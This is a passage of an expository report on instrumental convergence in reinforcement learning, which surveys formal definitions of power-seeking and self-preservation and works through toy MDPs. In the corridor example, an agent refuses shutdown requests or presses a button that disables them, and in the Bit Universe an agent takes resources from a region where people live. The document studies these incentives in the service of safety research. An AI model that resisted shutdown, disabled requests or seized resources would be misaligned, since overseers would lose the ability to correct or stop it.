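# Which reward functions give an agent convergent instrumental goals, and whether they can be rewritten so that they do not

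## Rewards, means and ends: the question and two small examples

Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that agents with very different final goals will share many intermediate goals. A program that plays chess and a program that proves theorems have unrelated goals, but both do better if they keep running, keep their options open and have more computing power. The hypothesis matters in AI safety because some intermediate goals, especially avoiding shutdown and gathering resources, could bring a capable AI system into conflict with the people who operate it.

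The hypothesis is only about most goals, so it leaves open which goals have the property, and whether a designer can rewrite such a goal to remove the unwanted intermediate goals without changing the task. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical scores, a goal is a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each situation the agent can be in. Both questions then become mathematical questions about reward functions.

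### Final and instrumental goals

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve something else. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will share some instrumental goals, including protecting themselves, protecting their goals from modification and acquiring resources. He called these "drives", meaning tendencies that will be "present unless explicitly counteracted".

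His standard example is a chess-playing robot. In the conference talk that accompanied the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) reasoned that the robot can play no more chess once someone turns it off, so it would give a very low rating to any action that lets this happen. The argument for acquiring resources is that an agent with more space, time, matter and free energy can do more towards almost any goal. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) condenses the shutdown argument: if the goal is to play good chess, and being off means playing none, then the agent should try to stay on.

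The conditional form is useful because it makes the conclusion's assumptions explicit. The goal must give weight to future games, and shutdown must end those games. A robot that cared only about its current move would not meet the first condition. The argument would also fail for a robot that scored being off as highly as winning.

Bostrom (2012) named the general thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. He held that some instrumental goals are convergent, meaning that reaching them makes an agent more likely to achieve its final goal across a wide range of final goals and situations. Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He discussed five such goals and attached conditions to each.

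| Convergent goal | Why it helps | Conditions and exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists later can act for its goal later | The final goal has to extend into the future |
| Goal-content integrity | An agent that keeps its present goals will go on acting for them | Credible commitments, other agents' preferences, preferences about one's own goals, or storage costs can favour a change |
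| Cognitive enhancement | Better reasoning makes for better decisions | An agent with reliable advisers may have little use for it |
| Technological perfection | Better methods get more valued output from the same inputs | Development and learning costs can exceed the gain |
| Resource acquisition | Matter and energy can serve almost any project | Gathering may not pay without cheap technology, or where rivals already hold the resources |

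An agent with a modest goal can still have convergent instrumental goals. Bostrom imagined an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can still use extra resources to keep checking the count, and each check slightly raises the probability of success. If nothing else competes for the agent's effort and it loses nothing by using resources, it never has a reason to stop.

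Bostrom also objected to the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People file tax returns without any urge to do so, because not filing would cause trouble that interferes with other things they care about. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, makes the same distinction using plane tickets, which travellers buy only because they want to be somewhere else. So an agent can resist shutdown even if its goal doesn't refer to shutdown.

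According to the entry, an action that helps with most goals, compared with doing nothing, is not necessarily a convergent instrumental goal, because it also has to be better than the alternatives. A $20,000 plane ticket to San Francisco would get a traveller there, but so would a $400 ticket, and a sensible traveller buys the cheaper one.

### Rewards, policies and values

Comparing alternatives requires a model that gives each option a score. The usual one is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of choice over time with five main parts: a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

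The discount factor, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 by which the model multiplies a reward for each step it lies in the future. If R₀ is the reward now, R₁ the reward one step later and so on, the agent's total score, its discounted return, is

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for 0.9 if it arrives one step from now and about 0.35 if it arrives ten steps from now. With γ = 0, only the present step counts, and researchers call such an agent myopic. The discount factor changes which behaviour scores best, so *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) uses "goal" to mean the reward function and the discount factor together.

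A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The value function V(s) gives the expected return of an agent that starts in state s and follows a given policy. The action-value function Q(s, a) gives the expected return of an agent that first takes action a in state s and follows the policy after that. Where the reward depends only on the state, the two are connected by

Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ × (expected V of the next state).

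An optimal policy has the highest expected return from every state, so in each state it picks an action with the highest Q. If there are finitely many states and actions, every reward function has at least one optimal policy and may have several.

The difference between ends and means corresponds to the difference between R and V. R is the reward a state gives directly, while V also counts the rewards that the state leads to. A state with no reward and a high value is worth entering only as a means. In these terms, a reward function gives an incentive for a behaviour when that behaviour is part of an optimal policy because of what it leads to. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, call an action convergently instrumental if it helps with a range of objectives, and they use the same value functions to define a formal measure of power.

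Optimal policies are an idealisation. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman trained systems rarely follow one in complex environments. Turner later argued in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that reward shapes a system during training and need not become its goal.

### The open problem

Joar Skalse, who was then finishing a doctorate at Oxford, published a research programme on reward functions in February 2025. In its opening part, *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, he describes discounted reward, as defined above, as the current default for expressing goals to AI systems, though he notes alternatives such as temporal logic and methods with several objectives. He expects rewards to stay important because other ways of instructing a system keep its abilities close to what people can already do. A chess program that learns only by imitating strong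 human players may become slightly better than they are, but it needs something like a reward to maximise if it is to invent new strategies and play far better than them.

A system that maximises a reward will also pursue any errors in it. The same agenda therefore includes the question of what can happen when the reward differs from what people intended, and it lists convergent instrumental subgoals as one candidate for a distinct type of failure. In his list of open problems, Skalse remarks that, in practice, not all reward functions seem to give rise to such goals. He then asks for three things.

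Skalse asks for a formal definition of convergent instrumental goals and an account of which reward functions give an agent an incentive to pursue them. He also asks about reward learning, which means inferring a reward function from human data because nobody can write a satisfactory one by hand. The data may be people's comparisons between two outputs, or demonstrations of a task. He wants to know whether the typical methods are likely to produce reward functions with the incentive. If they rarely did, the problem would be mostly theoretical. Finally, he asks whether a reward function that has the incentive can be translated into one that lacks it.

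Reward translation here means replacing a reward function with another that keeps the task but removes the incentive for a convergent instrumental goal. Without the requirement to keep the task, the problem would be trivial, because a reward function that is 0 everywhere gives no incentive to avoid shutdown or to do anything else. The known proposals differ largely in how much of the task must be kept.

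### The four-endings example

Two small MDPs make these questions concrete. The simpler one has six states: a start, a hub and four endings, A, B, C and D. From the start, the agent chooses between D, which represents shutdown, and the hub. From the hub, it chooses between A, B and C. Once it enters an ending, it stays there and collects that state's reward at every step. Turner and colleagues also model shutdown as a terminal state that no action leads out of.

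The reward depends only on the state. It is 0 at the start and at the hub, and γ is 0.9. An agent that chooses D arrives at step 1, so a reward of 1 per step there has a discounted total of 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9. Going through the hub takes one step longer, so the same reward per step at A, B or C has a discounted total of 8.1. Different reward functions then lead to different first moves.

| Reward per step | Return from D | Best return through the hub | Optimal first move |
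|---|---|---|---|
| A pays 1, the other endings 0 | 0 | 8.1 | Hub |
| B pays 1, the other endings 0 | 0 | 8.1 | Hub |
| D pays 1, the other endings 0 | 9 | 0 | Shutdown |
| All four endings pay 1 | 9 | 8.1 | Shutdown |
| A pays 1, D pays 0.85, B and C pay 0 | 7.65 | 8.1 | Hub |

An agent rewarded at A and an agent rewarded at B want to end up in different places, but both start by entering the hub. The hub gives no reward, but its value under the reward for A is 9 because the agent can move to A on the next step and stay there permanently. Entering the hub is a means to either end, and it both keeps the agent on and keeps its options open.

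The rewards that favour D are mathematically just as legitimate. If all four endings have equal reward, the agent shuts down at once, because going through the hub adds a step with no reward and leads to no better ending. In the last row, the optimal choice depends on the discount factor. Lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.8 makes the return 3.4 from D and 3.2 through the hub, so shutdown becomes optimal although no reward has changed.

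### The corridor example

In the four-endings example, the agent decides whether to shut down. The second example adds a person who may ask it to shut down. The example simplifies a grid world that Hudson uses, in which an agent heads for a target tile and has to cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. The grid also contains a button that disables such requests. The numbers below are illustrative and are not Hudson's.

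The agent gets a reward of 1, once, for reaching the target, which is one step away. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, reaching it without interruption is worth 0.9. A shutdown request comes on the way with probability 0.5, and the agent gets 0 if it shuts down. The agent can prevent the request by first going to the button, which takes one extra step. The agent therefore has three courses of action.

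| Course of action | Calculation | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Go direct and refuse any request | 0.9 × 1 | 0.9 |
| Press the button first, then go | 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 | 0.81 |
| Go direct and accept any request | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0 | 0.45 |

The optimal policy is to walk straight to the target and ignore the request. Pressing the button is better than complying, but ignoring the request achieves the same thing without the detour, just as there was a cheaper way to get what the $20,000 ticket provided. The reward therefore gives the agent no incentive to press the button as long as it can refuse the request without losing reward.

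Suppose the designers now make refusal impossible, for instance by wiring the request directly to the power supply. The top row disappears and the detour, at 0.81, becomes optimal. The reward function is unchanged and includes nothing about the button or shutdown. The detour is optimal because the agent is rewarded for reaching the target, which it cannot do after shutting down.

The strength of this incentive depends on the environment as well as the reward. The detour lowers the expected reward by a tenth of the target's value, while the risk of a request lowers it by half of that value. If the probability of a request were below 0.1, going directly to the target and accepting requests would score higher than the detour, and the same reward function would give the agent no reason to touch the button. We can therefore say which reward functions create an incentive only with respect to a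 given environment or class of environments.

The designers want the bottom row, in which the agent goes straight to the target and shuts down if someone asks. Under the original reward, this is the worst of the three courses. In a world this small, the designers could add one penalty for refusing and another for pressing the button. Hudson points out that this approach does not generalise to settings where designers cannot list every way of preventing a request, either because there are too many or because the agent finds one they missed.

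## How power-seeking and self-preservation are defined

Skalse first asks for a formal definition of convergent instrumental goals. Researchers had proposed several before he published his agenda, and Hudson has since added another. Some of these definitions apply to a single reward function, others require a distribution of reward functions, and one requires no reward. Skalse wants to know which reward functions create an incentive to pursue these goals, and a definition that averages over many reward functions cannot identify them.

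### Resources that widen an agent's choices

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), an early attempt to state Omohundro's argument mathematically, models the universe as a set of regions. Each region has a state, and at every step the agent chooses an action in each region. The agent also divides a pool of resources among the regions. The resources it assigns to a region determine which actions it can take there, and those actions may consume resources or produce new ones. Resources can be matter or energy, but also technology, since the right machine makes new actions possible.

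The agent's utility function scores the final state of each region and adds up the scores. The agent follows the strategy with the highest total among those its resources allow.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call an agent indifferent to a region if the region's score is the same whatever happens there. The agent acts in such a region only as a means to something elsewhere. To work out when it will take the region's resources, they define a "cheap lunch" as a plan for one region that gives back the resources it uses and produces some extra. An example is making solar panels, which uses energy at first and later returns it.

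- If a cheap lunch needs only resources that an optimal strategy leaves idle, then at least one optimal strategy takes resources from the region. The agent may gain nothing by this, but it loses nothing either.
- If the extra resources allow a higher score elsewhere than the agent could reach without them, then every optimal strategy takes resources from the region.
- The second result still holds if the agent cares somewhat about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there.

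Their toy model, the Bit Universe, shows how this works. Each region is a row of cells set to 0 or 1. The agent can burn a cell, permanently destroying it to gain one unit of energy, or use one unit to switch a cell between 0 and 1. It wants as many cells as possible set to 1, and it weights the cells by region.

For illustration, suppose the agent's own region has two cells at 0, each worth 1 if switched, and a second region, where people live, has two cells at 1, each with weight w. If the agent leaves the people's region alone, it can burn one of its own cells to switch the other, for a total of 1 + 2w. If it burns both of the people's cells, it can switch both of its own, for a total of 2. The agent therefore burns the people's cells if w is below 0.5, which includes the case where it is indifferent to them (w = 0).

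With w above 0.5, the agent leaves the people's region alone, but only because the cells there are already set as it wants. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that an agent with any positive weight on a region burns or sets to 1 every cell in that region, except possibly one. They use this result to answer the suggestion that a powerful AI system would ignore people or trade with them. In their model, the agent trades only as long as trading gains it more than taking would.

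The theorems apply to one utility function at a time, but they show why the incentive is convergent, because their conditions depend very little on what the agent values. The agent only has to care little enough about one region and have a use for more resources elsewhere.

The model's definition of a means is too narrow for the four-endings example. Extra resources in the model never hurt the agent, because it can leave them unused. But entering the hub in the example makes D unreachable, which hurts an agent rewarded at D.

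Self-preservation is also hard to represent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, because the agent stands outside the universe it acts on. They suggest representing death as a state of some region after which the agent's actions have no effect, but call such solutions crude and somewhat ad hoc. They also assume an agent that can always find the best strategy, so their theorems do not establish when a more limited system would start to behave this way.

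### POWER, an average over reward functions

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. For a state s, their measure is

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

V*(s) is the value of s under an optimal policy for the reward function R. E is the average over reward functions from some chosen distribution. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot control that reward.

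The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts a discounted total into a reward per step. If every state had a reward of 1, then V*(s) − R(s) would be γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which equals γ/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the factor would give 1. Without the factor, the totals would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

In the four-endings example, suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and γ is close to 1. The largest of n such rewards averages n/(n + 1), which gives the following scores.

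| State | Endings the agent can still choose | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A, B, C and D | 4/5 |
| Hub | A, B and C | 3/4 |
| D (shutdown) | D | 1/2 |

Turner and colleagues define one action as more power-seeking than another if it leads, on average, to states with higher POWER. In the example, both first moves, entering the hub and shutting down, reduce the agent's POWER from 4/5. Entering the hub reduces it less, so that move is power-seeking relative to shutting down.

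Besides POWER, which is defined for states, Turner and colleagues define the probability that an action is optimal for a reward function drawn from the distribution. With γ close to 1, entering the hub is optimal whenever the highest reward is at A, B or C, which has probability 3/4. The hub's POWER is also 3/4, but only because the rewards are uniform. Shutting down is optimal with probability 1/4, while the shutdown state's POWER is 1/2.

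The two quantities also depend differently on the discount factor. As γ falls towards 0, the agent compares only the rewards of the hub and D themselves. Each is equally likely to be higher, so each first move is optimal for half of the reward functions, but the hub's POWER is still 3/4 and D's is still 1/2.

An action that leads to more POWER can be optimal for fewer reward functions than one that leads to less. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3. The first action is optimal for only a third of reward functions and the second for two-thirds, because going through the more powerful state is a detour for most goals. The claim that optimal agents tend to seek POWER is therefore not true by definition and needs a proof.

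POWER depends heavily on the chosen distribution over reward functions. If the distribution contains only the function that gives a reward of 1 at D, shutdown has a POWER of 1 and the hub has a POWER of 0. If it contains only the function that gives a reward of 1 at A, the two values are swapped. With a single reward function, POWER is the state's optimal value, excluding the present reward and rescaled. "Seeking POWER" then means little more than moving to where the agent can get its reward, which any successful agent does.

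POWER can still help to describe a single agent if we calculate it separately from that agent's reward. We first score every state using a broad distribution over reward functions, such as the uniform one above, and then check whether the optimal policy for the agent's reward leads to high-scoring states. By that standard, an agent rewarded only at A seeks power and an agent rewarded only at D does not. This classification depends on the distribution we choose as well as on the agent's reward.

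POWER also assumes that the agent can find the best policy for any goal. This leads to the odd conclusion that a person at a lottery counter has the power to win, because some policy picks the winning ticket. Turner and colleagues therefore give a second version that replaces the optimal policy with the best policy the agent knows of.

They illustrate it with an agent choosing between two rooms. The left room leads to two endings, both easy to reach. The right room leads to three, but two of them each require one exact action out of an astronomically large number. With uniformly distributed rewards and γ close to 1, the right room has more POWER, 3/4 against 2/3. But an agent with no realistic chance of finding the two hidden actions has more power in the left room, because the right room offers it only one ending and scores 1/2.

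### Empowerment, a measure without goals

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure in 2005 that needs no reward function. Empowerment is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about what the agent will later observe. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) gives the original version for n steps as

empowerment = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Oₙ),

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. The A's are the agent's next n actions, Oₙ is the observation that follows them, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. Engineers call this quantity a channel capacity. They use it to measure how much information a telephone line can carry, and here the environment plays the part of the line.

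In a deterministic environment, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about. In the four-endings example, an agent at the hub can reach three endings in one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. At D, the agent's actions make no difference, so its empowerment is 0. At the start, the agent can reach either of two states in one step (1 bit) and any of four endings in two steps (2 bits).

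The measure concerns potential influence. Salge, Glackin and Polani explain in their introduction, *Empowerment* (2013), that an agent can calculate how it could affect the world without affecting it.

The results depend on what counts as an observation. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) defines empowerment with a sensor that selects the parts of the future state the agent cares about controlling. If the sensor in the four-endings example showed only whether the agent was on or off, the hub's empowerment would fall from 1.6 bits to 0, because the agent stays on in A, B and C.

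Turner and colleagues object that empowerment requires an arbitrary time horizon and does not account for the discount factor. In one of their examples, a state's empowerment depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even, so it does not converge as the horizon grows. In another, two states have equal empowerment although only one lets the agent choose a nearer and a later outcome independently. They accept that a version based on whole sequences of states might solve these problems.

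*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses a version of this kind and proves that it has a more basic limitation. An agent can have high empowerment and still be unable to achieve any goal it might have, because its influence may be over things irrelevant to those goals. The paper also compares empowerment with measures that do refer to goals, including one based on the probability of attaining each goal on a list. In simulations of random environments, the measures were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time.

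Suppose ending A in the four-endings example came in a thousand versions that differed only in the pattern of dust on the floor. The hub's empowerment would rise to about 10 bits, even though the agent had gained no options that mattered. The hub's POWER would also rise, from 3/4 to about 0.999, if the reward distribution gave every version an independent random reward, but it would stay at 3/4 if the distribution gave all the versions of A the same reward. Researchers can therefore use the reward distribution in POWER to specify which differences matter to the possible goals, whereas with empowerment they can only leave differences out by changing the sensor.

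### Benefiting from control over a variable

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to show what a particular agent has reason to influence, which neither POWER nor empowerment shows. These diagrams are graphs of a decision problem. One node stands for the agent's decision, others for facts about the world, and others for the agent's utility. Arrows show which variables directly affect which others.

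Under an earlier definition, an agent had an incentive whenever it would benefit from being able to set a variable at will. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that this includes outcomes the agent cannot bring about. By that definition, a chess program would always have an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if it had no way to do so.

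Everitt and colleagues therefore require that the agent's own decision can affect the variable. Let U be the agent's utility and X the variable in question. Let X_d be the value that X would take if the agent made decision d. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some decision d gives

E[U with X set to X_d] ≠ E[U].

The left side is the expected utility if the agent follows its optimal policy in every other respect, but X behaves as though the agent had chosen d. If the two sides differ, the agent's influence over X affects its utility. If an optimal policy changes X but X does not affect utility, the two sides are equal, so side effects do not count.

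A diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision through X to the utility. Everitt and colleagues apply this test to a system that recommends posts and gets its reward from clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the system may have an incentive to manipulate those opinions.

One proposal is to reward a recommender system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. The system then has no incentive to change the user's opinions, because doing so earns no reward, but it still has a reason to recommend posts that the user would like. This works only if the model predicts what the user would have clicked on before the system influenced them.

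The graph test shows where an incentive is possible, but the full definition is needed to determine whether it exists for particular numbers. In the corridor example, the agent's choice of route affects whether a shutdown request arrives, and the request can affect the reward, so the graph allows an incentive to influence the request.

If the agent can refuse requests, it goes straight to the target and earns 0.9 whether or not a request arrives. It has no control incentive on the request, but it has one on shutdown, because accepting every request would cut its expected reward to 0.45.

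If refusal is impossible, the agent presses the button first and gets an expected reward of 0.81. If requests arrived as though the agent had not pressed it, the expected reward would be 0.405. The agent therefore has a control incentive on the request as well.

Such an incentive can exist even if the agent never acts on it. Suppose the probability of a request is 0.05 instead of 0.5, and refusal is still impossible. The detour is then no longer worth taking, since going direct earns 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. But the agent would earn 0.9 if it could prevent requests without a detour, so it still has an incentive under the definition, which considers what the agent would benefit from controlling but not what it would have to give up to do so.

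Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs do not show how strong an incentive is, and that using them requires knowing the causal structure beforehand. Their analysis also covers only one decision, though it can handle an MDP if that decision is the choice of a whole policy, as in the corridor calculations above.

### Testing for self-preservation

Hudson defines self-preservation with a thought experiment. Suppose an agent were guaranteed to keep its goal even when someone asked to change it. If the guarantee would change which actions are optimal, the possibility of losing the goal must have been influencing the agent's behaviour. If the same actions remain optimal, the agent has no reason to do anything about such requests.

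Hudson includes the agent's goal in the state of the world. Each state consists of the agent's current goal and everything else, so the agent is part of the environment and its goal can change. Shutdown is the case where the new goal is to do nothing.

The guarantee changes the transition probabilities. If a request through the designated channel would have changed the goal, the agent now keeps its old goal, and the rest of the world turns out as before. A goal is corrigible if this change never alters the set of optimal actions, for any current state and any set of future states the guarantee covers.

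In the corridor, the guarantee means that the agent continues to the target even after it accepts a request. The table shows the test results for three versions of the example and compares them with the control incentive on the request.

| Version of the corridor | Optimal now | Optimal with the guarantee | Persistence test | Control incentive on the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal possible, request probability 0.5 | Go direct and refuse (0.9) | Go direct, and either refuse or accept (0.9) | Incentive | No |
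| Refusal impossible, request probability 0.5 | Press the button first (0.81) | Go direct (0.9) | Incentive | Yes |
| Refusal impossible, request probability 0.05 | Go direct (0.855) | Go direct (0.9) | No incentive | Yes |

The disagreement in the top row comes from the choice of variable. The agent there resists shutdown by refusing, so it does not need to control the request. The disagreement in the bottom row arises because the persistence test finds an incentive only where the possibility of losing the goal changes what is optimal, and here the detour loses more reward than it saves. The test therefore better reflects how an optimal agent will behave, but its result can change with the amount of reward lost by resisting, so an agent that passes might fail if resisting lost it less reward.

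The test does not show why an agent protects its goal. Suppose a myopic agent gets a reward of 1 if its goal is unchanged after the present step. It will refuse any change to its goal because it values keeping the goal as an end, not for the sake of future rewards. The test still finds an incentive, because with the guarantee in place, accepting the change would be just as good for the agent as refusing it.

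Hudson excludes such cases by defining a class of "basic" goals. A goal is basic if its reward depends only on the agent's action and the rest of the world, not on which goal the agent has before or after the action. The corridor agent's goal is basic because reaching the target earns a reward of 1 whatever goal the agent has when it arrives. If a basic goal fails the persistence test, the agent must be protecting the goal as a means of earning reward. This is the form of self-preservation that Omohundro described, and Hudson's method for rewriting goals is designed to remove it.

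The test covers only changes that someone requests through a designated channel. In the four-endings example, nobody asks the agent to shut down, so even the reward at A passes, although it leads the agent to avoid D. The test also does not cover gathering resources or keeping options open, unless they help the agent avoid a requested change.

### Which definitions apply to a single reward function

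Only a definition that applies to one reward function at a time can separate reward functions that create an incentive from those that do not. Three of the definitions apply this way, though each covers a different kind of behaviour.

| Definition | What it starts from | What it gives | Applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benson-Tilsen and Soares's resource model | A utility function over regions, and the resources each action uses and produces | Conditions under which every optimal strategy takes a region's resources | A single utility function |
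| POWER | An MDP and a distribution of reward functions | A score for each state | A distribution |
| Probability that an action is optimal | An MDP and a distribution of reward functions | A probability for each action | A distribution |
| Empowerment | Transition probabilities, a sensor and a time horizon | A number of bits for each state | No reward function |
| Instrumental control incentive | A utility function and the causal structure of one decision | Yes or no for each variable | A single utility function |
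| Persistence test | A goal, and an environment in which requests can change it | Yes or no for resistance to those requests | A single reward function with its discount factor |

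## What holds for most reward functions

Averaging over reward functions can show how common it is for them to create an incentive, but not which ones do. Turner and colleagues' main theorems concern the number of reward functions for which each of two choices is optimal. They show that, among closely related reward functions, the choice that leaves more options open is optimal for at least as many as the other. Later work extends this counting argument to agents that do not choose optimally. Philosophers have since disputed what can be inferred from it about agents that people might actually build.

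### Counting the arrangements of a reward

In the four-endings example, suppose the reward per step is 0.6 at A, 0.3 at B, 0 at C and 1 at D. The agent shuts down, because D is both the best ending and the nearest. There are 24 ways to assign these four numbers to the four endings, and each is a different reward function. D gets the 1 in six of them. In the other 18, the 1 goes to A, B or C, and the optimal first move is to enter the hub.

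Turner and colleagues call the full set of rearrangements the orbit of the reward function. It includes those that also move the rewards of the start and the hub, so there are 720 arrangements if all six rewards differ. If the agent maximises its average reward over unlimited time, the rewards of the start and the hub make no difference, because it only passes through those states. Entering the hub is then optimal for 540 of the 720 arrangements, still three-quarters.

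Turner and colleagues define "most" more weakly than everyday usage does. Under their definition, entering the hub beats shutdown for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly favour the hub as strictly favour shutdown. Ties are not counted, and an even split is enough. They therefore add conditions under which the reverse statement is false, so that in at least some orbits more members strictly favour the hub than shutdown.

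The proof pairs reward functions. Suppose a reward function makes shutdown strictly better than entering the hub. If we swap the rewards of D and A, the agent can get at A the reward it could previously get only at D, and D has A's old, lower reward. Entering the hub is now strictly better. Repeating the swap restores the original function, so two different functions that favour shutdown cannot become the same function that favours the hub. Each function that favours shutdown therefore has its own partner that favours the hub, so at least as many functions favour the hub as favour shutdown.

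In this example, D can swap rewards with any of three endings.

| Reward function | A | B | C | D | Optimal first move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | Shutdown |
| Swap D and A | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | Hub |
| Swap D and B | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | Hub |
| Swap D and C | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | Hub |

The three swaps put the highest reward in three different places, so no two of them ever produce the same function. Every function that favours shutdown therefore has three partners that favour the hub, which gives the ratio of 18 to 6. Turner and colleagues proved only that at least as many reward functions favour the side with more options as favour the other side. They conjectured that a larger advantage in options would produce a larger majority. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proved the conjecture. If going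 right leads to 500 copies of the options on the left, going right is better for at least 500 times as many reward functions as going left is.

### What the theorems assume

Turner and colleagues' theorems cover optimal policies in MDPs with finitely many states and actions and rewards that depend only on the state. They also require a symmetry in the environment. There must be a way of swapping states that turns every option available after one choice into an option available after the other. An "option" here is the discounted time the agent spends in each state under some policy.

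One theorem holds for every discount factor. Suppose the options available after action X contain a copy of those available after action Y, and the agent can reach the states that follow X or Y only by taking one of those two actions. Then X is the optimal choice between the two for most reward functions.

The four-endings example does not satisfy this, because the agent reaches shutdown (D) one step sooner than any other ending. This difference can reverse the count. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of 1, 0.95, 0.92 and 0, shutdown is optimal in 18 of the 24 arrangements, because a slightly lower reward gives a higher return when it arrives one step earlier. If the agent had to pass through a waiting state before D, the symmetry would hold and the theorem would apply at every discount factor.

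The other main theorem requires less symmetry but applies only to agents that maximise average reward. For such an agent, only the states it keeps visiting in the long run matter, so the time taken to reach them makes no difference. If one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, and neither shares states with the remaining outcomes, most reward functions favour ending up in the larger set. The four-endings example meets these conditions.

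Turner and colleagues derive their conclusion about shutdown from this theorem. For any one state in which the agent could stay forever, ending up somewhere else is better under most reward functions, provided there are alternatives. The agent may still pass through that state, as when a robot stands idle in the middle of a room for a while and then moves on. But it cannot leave a terminal state such as shutdown, so it can end up elsewhere only by never shutting down.

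They illustrate this with the video game *Pac-Man*. In one position, moving left takes the player into a ghost, while other directions leave thousands of endings within reach. If the rules stay the same and the reward varies, most reward functions favour staying alive, although most of them look nothing like the game's score.

Environments with irregular randomness may not contain the exact copies that the theorems require, and in many real tasks the agent cannot observe the whole state. Turner and colleagues expect their conclusions to hold in such cases but do not prove it.

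### Agents that do not optimise

Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption of optimality. They consider any procedure that takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and assigns a probability to each outcome. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if some permutation of the parameter makes it favour the second set whenever it favoured the first. If there are n such permutations, and the parameters they produce are all permitted and all different, then at least n times as many parameters in each orbit favour the second set as favour the first. The proof uses the same swapping argument as before.

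Many procedures satisfy this. Turner and Tadepalli compare several using a version of *Pac-Man* with three endings. The table below applies the same procedures to the four-endings example, assigning rewards of 10, 5, 2 and 0 to the endings in all 24 possible ways. It does not adjust for the extra step through the hub.

| How the agent chooses an ending | Hub more probable | Equal | Shutdown more probable |
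|---|---|---|---|
| The highest reward | 18 | 0 | 6 |
| The lowest reward | 18 | 0 | 6 |
| At random, with probability proportional to e raised to the reward | 18 | 0 | 6 |
| At random among endings with a reward of at least 3 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| At random among all endings | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Always D | 0 | 0 | 24 |

Even an agent that tries to do as badly as possible mostly avoids shutdown, because the worst ending is also usually A, B or C. The fourth row describes a satisficer, an agent that accepts any ending above a threshold. No arrangement makes it more likely to shut down than to stay on, although some researchers have hoped that satisficers would be safer than maximisers. This result depends on how the satisficer chooses among acceptable endings. If it picked shutdown whenever shutdown was good enough, it would shut down in 12 of the 24 arrangements. The agent in the last row is not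 retargetable, since no change in the reward affects what it does.

The agent that picks an ending at random enters the hub with probability 3/4, but the reward does not affect its choice, so the agent has no incentive, in the sense defined earlier, to stay on. Retargetability is enough to produce a statistical tendency in behaviour, even without an incentive.

How often the agent enters the hub also depends on whether it chooses between endings or between first moves. If it picked a first move at random, rather than an ending, it would enter the hub only half the time. Turner and Tadepalli compare the two cases to turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a random destination.

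### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli's main application is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. Points are so rare that the game was notoriously hard for learning algorithms. They ask how the agent's behaviour would change if someone permuted the reward.

The player has five first moves: up, down, left, right and jump. Suppose every move except down leads to death. If the reward depended only on the first move, most permutations of it would favour one of the four fatal moves. Most would favour going down if the reward depended on the final outcome, because survival keeps far more outcomes within reach. An agent therefore tends to survive only if it can be retargeted between outcomes.

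Another example is an agent that works out which screens it could be looking at after 1,000 steps and heads for the one with the highest reward. Leaving the first room lets the agent reach many more screens, with different surroundings, scores and items. If n times as many screens require leaving the room as do not, then at least n times as many permutations of the reward function favour leaving as favour staying.

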